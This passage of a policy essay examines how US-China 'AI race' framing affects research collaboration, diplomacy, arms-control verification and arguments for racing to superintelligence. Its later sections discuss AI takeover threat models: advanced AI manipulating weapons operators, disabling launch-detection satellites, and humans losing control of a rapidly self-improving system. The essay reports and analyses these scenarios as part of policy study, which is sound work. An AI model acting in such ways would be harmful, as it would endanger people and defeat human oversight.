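The only recent exclusion specific to AI research was largely accidental. On March 23, 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad American database of sanctioned entities. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database contained dozens of Chinese names, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Four days later the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and said they had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The rules applied to a narrower list kept by the US Treasury.

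China's largest scientific association reacted much more strongly than the mistake deserved. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the association said it would stop funding scholars to attend that year's conference and would not recognise papers accepted there. This matters to the conference because Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers in 2025, according to KrASIA. Sanctions law caused the dispute, not talk of a race, but distrust made it worse. In a friendlier period, the association might have waited for a correction.

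### What the restrictions protect

Defenders of these policies want to stop China's military and intelligence services from benefiting from research that foreign taxpayers fund. ASPI reported in 2018 that Australian universities were collaborating with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and with support from Australian government grants. OMB says its rule would keep federal money from supporting activities that might endanger American defence or intelligence.

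Ding's study of nuclear safety technology suggests that specialists pass on complicated know-how by working side by side, and that much of it never gets into a paper. Defenders of restrictions therefore have a reasonable case for limiting close collaboration on, say, guidance systems for drones, even if researchers publish most of their joint work and the Chinese military can read it.

The case for broad restrictions is weaker, because they also harm research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases its main finding, stated in the title, on data covering more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers. Wagner similarly found that China's papers with foreign co-authors had a citation impact 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average between 2018 and 2022, whereas its purely domestic papers reached the average only around 2024. Collaboration may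 not explain the whole difference, since stronger researchers find foreign partners more easily. Wagner also argues that restrictions mostly end the less valuable partnerships, which are of little security concern, while scientists make an effort to keep the valuable ones.

### What caused the decline?

China's growing research base explains much of the fall in shares. It may also have made Chinese scientists less likely to seek American partners, since they can now find good colleagues at home. The pandemic probably contributed too, by making travel and study abroad harder. International undergraduate enrolment in the United States fell by 14 per cent in autumn 2020 and by another 8 per cent a year later. But the pandemic affected every country, so it does not easily explain why China's collaboration with the United States fell the most, and ASPI's count of joint work peaked before the pandemic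 began.

Fear of espionage fits the timing better. ASPI notes that the downturn coincided with the China Initiative and concludes that restrictions are having an effect. Funding for joint research with China also fell in other countries. Australia's main research council spent A$90 million on projects with China-based collaborators in 2019 and A$33 million in 2024. Britain's funding for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Neither country was a serious contender to beat China to advanced AI, so worry about research security explains these cuts more naturally than a wish to win a race does.

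If race framing about AI had been the main cause, collaboration on AI should have fallen earlier and further than collaboration in other fields. The early evidence suggests the opposite. In ETO's data, joint American and Chinese work on AI rose slightly in 2021 while collaboration in other fields was falling. Wagner found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and several other fields with military uses, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and dentistry. Wagner's result is weaker evidence than ETO's because Chinese computer scientists may have replaced American partners with partners from other countries. It also misses collaborations that fear prevented from starting, and Wagner says the data cannot isolate the effect of any policy.

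Scientists may also have changed how they describe their work, but the evidence is mixed. Wagner compared samples of several thousand computer science papers from before and after 2018. The word "cryptography" became 63 per cent rarer in papers with a Chinese affiliation, but only 6 per cent rarer worldwide. Wagner interprets such changes as a sign that researchers were avoiding sensitive language. However, words with military associations as a group became 122 per cent more common in the Chinese-affiliated papers, compared with 86 per cent worldwide, and "drone" rose more than sevenfold. This counts against Wagner's interpretation, because researchers who wanted their work to look harmless would surely have avoided "drone" first.

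There is some evidence that hostile talk about China damages collaboration. The Committee of 100 cites a survey in which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations found that polarising discussion of China had hurt the ability of American academic centres, think tanks and other organisations to work with Chinese partners. The survey covered discussion of China as a whole, and talk of an AI race is only one part of that.

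Race framing about AI could have mattered more after 2021, when joint AI research seems to have weakened. But by then the United States had also restricted chip exports and some AI companies were publishing less, so the timing alone doesn't show which of them weakened it. Comparing AI with other sensitive fields, such as advanced materials, would help. If joint papers have fallen faster in AI since 2022, something specific to AI is responsible, possibly race framing. If they have fallen at the same rate, general distrust between the two countries is probably enough to explain the decline.

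## Has the framing kept governments from agreeing on AI?

Distrust has discouraged American and Chinese scientists from working together, but it has not stopped their governments from talking about AI. Between 2024 and 2026 the two governments reached several modest understandings, none with inspections or penalties. In the same period, American politicians cited China when they rejected other proposals, but China may not have been the reason. Other explanations fit some of these decisions at least as well.

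### Refusals

At a summit on AI hosted by France and India in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. The statement listed shared priorities, such as wider access to the technology, but contained no binding obligations.

Vice President Vance told the summit that the United States led in AI and planned to stay ahead. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. But he spent much of the speech attacking European regulation, and his government did not immediately explain why it had refused to sign the statement. British officials said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Britain was not trying to beat China to superintelligence, and China signed, so the countries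 in Paris did not divide according to their sides in the supposed race.

Anthropic also criticised the summit, but it wanted more attention both to AI's risks and to "the need for democracies to keep the lead". People who want stronger international action on safety don't always want less talk of winning.

The clearest case of a politician using the race to turn down a safety proposal came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

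1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

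Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. When a reporter asked President Trump about the idea the next day, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

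This is a very clear example for critics of race framing, but Trump also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that "won't happen". A president who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down, even without a rival. David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, objected on other grounds. He told the company leaders that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to.

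Amodei disagreed with Trump, but his plan also treated AI development as a race. He argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up America's lead. The disagreement was partly about whether that lead was big enough to sacrifice some of it for safety.

Race talk can also make it risky to be seen with people from the other side. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reported that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that Sanders and others who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. This is one case, and nobody has shown that the attacks changed what Sanders or anyone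 else did, but congressional staff who saw them might hesitate to invite a Chinese scientist to testify.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The US and China did not sign anything. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so. Their statement also covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way, which might matter as much in a crisis.

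Talks then stopped for more than a year. They resumed after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting AI models, but China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue.

Xi visited Washington that September, less than two weeks after Trump rejected the slowdown. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' almost identically worded accounts of what they agreed. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House promised another exchange by November, and the Chinese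 promised one in November.

The two governments therefore agreed to talk again and open a line of communication. Neither passage defines an incident or specifies who must report one or how soon. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures (modest steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding), not arms control.

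The November talks in Shenzhen produced bigger claims but less written text. Trump and Xi met there on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, at the same gathering, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control.

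Bessent described a further agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the second would let a drone choose its own target, as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so no text shows which version Xi accepted. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

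Smaller groups have made written commitments that go a little further. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

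| When | Who agreed | What they undertook | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Affirmed the need for human control over nuclear weapons use | Yes, in an official account of the meeting |
| February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Shared priorities for AI | Yes |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Further talks and an incident channel | Yes, in each government's account |
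| November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, without the US or China | Outside testing "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | Yes |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Some guardrails for AI, without details | Announced after the talks |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions or major operations | No |

### Military AI

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a text. They gave themselves until 2026 to draft elements of an agreement.

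Many countries have grown impatient and taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote but cannot make them binding. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to support continued work towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

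The reasons diplomats have given are mostly about law and procedure. American officials long preferred a non-binding code of conduct, arguing that the laws of war already apply and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia also says existing law is enough, and wants to keep discussions in Geneva, where it has a veto. Chinese diplomats have supported banning some autonomous weapons, but they define the worst kind so narrowly (for example, it must be impossible to switch off) that a ban might cover almost no weapons that anyone wants to build.

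The American commission that said in 2021 that the country "must win" opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for reasons closer to the ones critics worry about. This was partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises, and partly because it saw no good way to check whether countries were complying. Someone could hold both views without thinking of AI as a race, though they are consistent with the report's emphasis on winning.

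A separate series of summits has produced non-binding agreements on responsible military use of AI more broadly. The United States and China both endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them, Reuters reported. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

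The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. This is the best example of an official at the talks naming competition as an obstacle, but he was describing an actual race, and his own country signed anyway. Some delegates said countries hesitated because relations between the United States and Europe were strained. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before.

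The race explanation does not fit the pattern of signatures very well. Fifty countries did not sign in A Coruña, and most of them have no hope of leading in military AI. The United States changed its position on both the UN resolution and the summit declaration between 2024 and 2026, but the Biden administration had also believed it was competing with China. The change came with a new administration that had a different attitude to international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A government with that view would refuse many declarations unrelated to China.

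### Inspections and secrets

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the dangers of AI, said on American television in September 2026 that it "should be easy to cooperate" with China on slowing down. He reasoned that Chinese developers face the same problems and will come to the same conclusion. But even if both countries want a limit, they can still be unable to agree on one.

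In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained how the need for inspection can prevent arms control agreements. Each side needs to inspect the other closely enough to be confident that it isn't cheating, but such close inspection may also reveal things that make the inspected country easier to attack or overtake. If catching cheating requires more inspection than a country can safely accept, no deal is possible, even when both sides would gain from it.

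A simplified version of the argument uses five quantities. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat. A country that cheats gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *P* if it is caught. Inspections deter cheating when

*qP* ≥ (1 − *q*)*G*, which simplifies to *q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *P*).

Suppose that the deal itself is worth *B* to the inspected country, and that closer inspections reveal more secrets, costing it *qL*. It will accept them only if *q* ≤ *B*/*L*. So a deal is possible only when

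*G*/(*G* + *P*) ≤ *B*/*L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* and *P* are both 1, *B* is 3 and *L* is 5. Inspectors then need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and the inspected country will accept inspections that give them up to a 60 per cent chance, so a deal is possible. If officials come to believe that a small secret lead would be decisive, and *G* rises to 3, inspectors need a 75 per cent chance. That is more than the country will accept, so a deal is no longer possible. Race framing could do harm in this way even where the main obstacle is technical, because it can persuade officials that cheating would be worthwhile.

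Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services, so Saddam Hussein had good reasons to obstruct inspectors even where he had no banned weapons left to hide.

For AI, the trade-off depends on what the inspectors are checking. Counting a country's chips reveals relatively little, because a rival probably already has good estimates of the country's total computing power and the locations of data centres it might attack. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large data centres are easy to find. But a count, like a satellite photograph, cannot show whether the chips are being used to run a hospital's software or to plan an air campaign.

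Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know what the chips had computed. The most direct way is to read the developer's training records, but these contain the methods that companies guard most carefully. Yonadav Shavit proposed a less revealing way in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. If the check took place on computers that both sides trusted, inspectors could be told little more than whether it passed. In the formula, this lowers *L* without lowering *q*. Halving *L* to 2.5 in the example would make a deal possible again even with *G* at 3. But rival governments would first have to trust the chips and the checking computers, which would be hard for countries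 that suspect each other of hiding backdoors in hardware.

Checking a finished model is harder. Inspectors would need to run it to see what it can do, and might discover weaknesses they could exploit or techniques they could copy. They also could not be sure they had seen the most capable version, because a copy of a model fits on a few disks and is easy to hide.

A promise to keep weapons under human control may be the hardest to check. A drone that needs human approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its operators could change the software in minutes. To confirm Bessent's understanding, American inspectors would have to read the code of Chinese weapons and watch how Chinese officers use them in wartime, and neither army would allow such inspections.

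Vaynman and Tristan Volpe generalised the point in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), arguing that limits on a technology are hardest to agree on when inspectors cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones and when it is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. Both conditions apply to AI.

Amodei's plan has the same trade-off between its first and third steps. Outside evaluators with an employee's access can verify a great deal inside an American company. If the United States and China used this method on each other, Chinese evaluators would work inside Anthropic and see how it trains its models, but in June 2026 the American government would not even let foreigners use its best models.

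However, inspections cannot explain every failure to agree. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement and the A Coruña declaration, although neither required inspections.

### Trouble inside the talks

The Geneva meeting in 2024 went badly partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. One of the two Americans in charge was Tarun Chhabra, whom WIRED had linked to the work behind the chip controls. He led the talks even though he believed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, a belief that may not have reassured the Chinese delegation.

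The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as treating it partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialised channel for managing risks.

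In 2026 responsibility for the dialogue moved to the two countries' trade negotiators, who already met often. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that this would pull the dialogue towards trade questions such as export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept off the agenda because they fear that bargaining over chips would crowd out the technical work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that this work needs more than the backing of two presidents, which produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up.

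None of these problems comes from the word "race". Governments could fix several of them by choosing delegates and agendas more carefully, even while telling voters they intended to win the AI race.

### How much does the framing add?

Calling AI development a race has not kept the two governments from talking, or from making promises that require little of them. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and later that month agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. It is harder to tell whether the framing has kept them from agreeing on anything more demanding.

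The arms race framing probably adds a little to distrust, though less than actions such as chip controls do. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The meeting still went ahead. Bessent said competition had "nothing to do with" the understanding on military AI, which suggests that officials can keep competition separate from such understandings when they want to.

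The framing adds less to the verification problem. Models are easy to copy and chips have many uses, whatever people call the competition. Race talk makes verification harder only if it convinces officials that a small amount of cheating would bring a decisive lead. There are also serious arguments for that belief, and some officials would hold it even if nobody called AI development a race.

The framing probably matters most in domestic politics. Johnson used the race as a direct reason for Congress not to act quickly, and Sanders's opponents used China to question his judgement. Blocking regulation at home could also weaken later diplomacy, because a government that cannot slow down its own companies cannot offer a rival a slowdown in negotiations. But Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also describes a president who prefers minimal regulation and allies who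 dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided on AI regulation too. Trump and his allies would still have had several arguments against a slowdown without the race.

A reputation for toughness can also make it politically easier for leaders to negotiate. Bessent, who had insisted that only the United States should set the global standard, went on to lead the American side of the talks. That would have been harder for someone whom opponents could call soft on China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, similarly wants both tighter chip controls and an AI safety dialogue, which he hopes will lead to some limits on each country's AI.

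### Did alarm bring the leaders to the table?

Fear may have done more than goodwill to revive talks on AI between the United States and China in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 7, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. No Chinese institution joined Anthropic's programme to help defenders, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

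By September the alarm had spread. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the US-China talks would be the first official ones in Trump's second term devoted only to AI, and noted that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said AI was at the top of the leaders' agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks to humanity.

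The alarm that preceded official talks on AI was mostly about what AI could do, not about losing a race. Race rhetoric had been prominent in Washington since the start of Trump's second term, but the talks came only after models became visibly more dangerous, much as the Cold War hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis.

The rivalry helped make the danger a diplomatic matter. Chinese officials worried about Mythos partly because Americans controlled it. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the planned agenda included tensions caused by the competition itself as well as risks from the models. Bessent said it was important for "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" to be more transparent to each other, a ranking that treats AI development as a race.

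Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators went further and claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Trump was telling reporters at the time that America was ahead.

In the simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's argument, fear of an AI accident makes a deal easier to reach, because it makes the deal more valuable and so raises *B*. In the earlier example, raising *B* from 3 to 4 would let the inspected country accept inspections with up to an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat, which is enough for a deal even with *G* at 3. Fear that the rival is about to win makes a deal harder to reach, because it raises *G* and so the amount of inspection needed. The attack on Hugging Face and the release of Mythos probably raised both *B* and *G*, because each was a warning about AI and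 also evidence of how much an advanced model could do for whoever had it.

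## What is the best case for treating AI as a race to be won?

People who want the United States to win an AI race often fear advanced AI as much as their critics do. They think that someone will build superintelligence soon, that whoever builds it first may dominate everyone else, and that a democracy would do less harm with that power than a dictatorship. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one that makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow developers in rival countries.

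They find four assumptions behind this position: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or soon will. The last assumption is doubtful for China, as described earlier, but the case for racing requires only a serious chance that China will start.

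### A lead buys time

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI would arrive as early as 2027. He expected AI to start improving itself very quickly at about that point, and thought the size of the leader's advantage would then matter a great deal. A country one or two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing for extra safety work, while a country one or two months ahead would have to keep going. The leader could also use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that the 2027 forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

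Dario Amodei made a related argument in an October 2024 essay, which called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente", according to the physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks it is flawed and bad for American security. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about racing, because if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. He therefore sees a clear American lead, protected by chip controls, as a way to avoid the most dangerous kind of race.

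In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a bigger advantage takes more precautions, which supports this argument up to a point. The United States also seems to have a lead it could partly give up to take precautions, since *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's.

But the leader has to be willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. In September 2026 Amodei in effect asked the United States to give up some of its lead, and President Trump replied that he wanted to keep it. One president's answer doesn't prove that every government would refuse, but a government that has told voters second place would be a disaster will find it hard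 to slow down on purpose.

Racing can also leave less time for safety work, even if it widens the leader's lead. Suppose that without a race the United States would reach superintelligence in six years and China in seven. If both race, the United States gets there in three years and China in five. The American lead doubles from one year to two, but the total time for safety work before China reaches superintelligence falls from seven years to five.

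A defender can answer that two years at the end could be more useful for safety than seven years now, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have powerful AI to study, and advanced models might do much of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true of technical research, but not of laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however capable the models are. They add that a test showing a model to be unsafe is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. The dispute depends on how much safety work has to wait for more advanced models, which nobody knows.

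A lead is also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. If China can steal an American model's weights, the United States may not have a two-year lead to use.

### If a rival could win outright

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI makes most sense if the loser could never catch up. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that this might be the case because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. A nuclear arsenal might not protect the loser, because a very advanced AI could find its submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or disable the satellites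 that detect launches. Amodei was not sure that any of this was possible, but thought the stakes too high to assume it wasn't.

Someone who accepts this can also defend the language of a race. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and mild talk of innovation and partnership may leave them complacent until it is too late to protect laboratories or control chip exports. This worry has some historical support, since the CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. Katzke and Futerman report that advocates of racing consider attempts at cooperation potentially "dangerously naive".

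However, alarm about China can leave officials complacent about AI itself. An official who believes in the race may fund data centres and counter-espionage while ignoring the chance that Americans lose control of their own system. Rendall and colleagues also argue that governments are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence if they think it is fantasy, though they may then neglect its dangers. If American officials raise the alarm at home, Chinese officials will hear it too.

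### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove that superintelligence is far off or less powerful than its advocates think. They take two beliefs that make racing attractive and ask what else follows from them:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean for it.

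Together these beliefs imply a risk of preventive attack. If China's leaders thought an American project was about to leave them defenceless, they might attack its data centres or chip factories, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win. In the first case, China would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. In the second, the Americans would have to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. In the third, the race would be very close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

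Spying creates another problem. If China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The assumptions behind the case for racing also imply a risk of losing control. For the first state to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve so fast that nobody else could catch up. Methods for controlling one version might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely, and its consequences worse, if superintelligence is as powerful as the case for racing assumes.

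Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would concentrate power at home. The few people controlling a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably also defeat their own country's courts and legislature. Amodei partly agrees, and lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among those who might abuse AI. He would ban using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. Current Affairs overlooks these warnings when it accuses him of reducing the world to good democracies and bad autocracies. Katzke and Futerman's objection is stronger. They argue that a government building superintelligence quickly and in secret would escape the public oversight that such limits depend on.

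This critique is hard for advocates of racing to answer, because if they reply that superintelligence would not be decisive, they lose their main reason to race. But each danger depends on a disputed forecast. The risk of attack depends on how alarming the rival's AI looks. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could solve the problem of control within months, whereas 40 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. And an American might prefer some risk of dictatorship at home to being dominated by a government that is already authoritarian.

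Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is close to building it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It does better to continue. Pointing out the 10 per cent risk would not change that, but an agreement that cut the 20 per cent risk to 5 per cent would.

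The same is true of the payoffs that critics of racing use to illustrate their argument. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before it is better to hold back too.

| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
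| After counting the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 1 in 3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 1 in 9 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the order of the numbers is enough to show that the dangers they describe are not sufficient to refute the case for racing. In the third row, a state does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the fourth row, which adds the benefits of cooperation. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether rivals can make an agreement worth having.

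Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project without watching all uses of AI, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They base this on Vaynman and Volpe's work on arms control. But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where inspections would expose too many military and economic secrets. Both pairs may be right, since Katzke and Futerman are writing about a few giant projects and Vaynman and Volpe about AI in general. Katzke and Futerman's case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers build superintelligence in smaller data centres, which they acknowledge could happen.

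Fortune (2026) reported in July that American AI laboratories wanted a government-backed slowdown with the same verified rules for everyone, because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This suggests that competitors can prefer mutual restraint to racing. But the United States and China have no shared government that could enforce such rules, as those companies do.

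Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung contributed to this paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three are not independent.

### Getting through the uncertain period sooner

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

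Kreps also expects AGI to make mistakes less likely once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and to find risks that its planners had missed. If the two sides' systems made similar forecasts, each government would be less likely to misread the other.

She objects to treating AGI as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", which she says is how people currently describe the race. Her argument instead assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use.

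In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger. Companies used to hold back some finished models for many months. By 2025 they were typically giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that commercial competition shortens testing, though better procedures may account for some of the time saved.

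Kreps's argument depends on AI development being both fast and open, but the evidence on openness since she wrote is discouraging. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment in 2026. Her historical argument is also questionable. American intelligence agencies knew by September 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, but the Cuban missile crisis still happened a year later. Better information about capabilities had not removed the danger, although uncertainty about Soviet intentions remained.

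Kreps and Brundage also make very different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. Shortening a 25-year period of uncertainty to ten years might prevent several crises, but shortening a two-year period to 18 months would prevent few and would take six months from safety work that already had little time.

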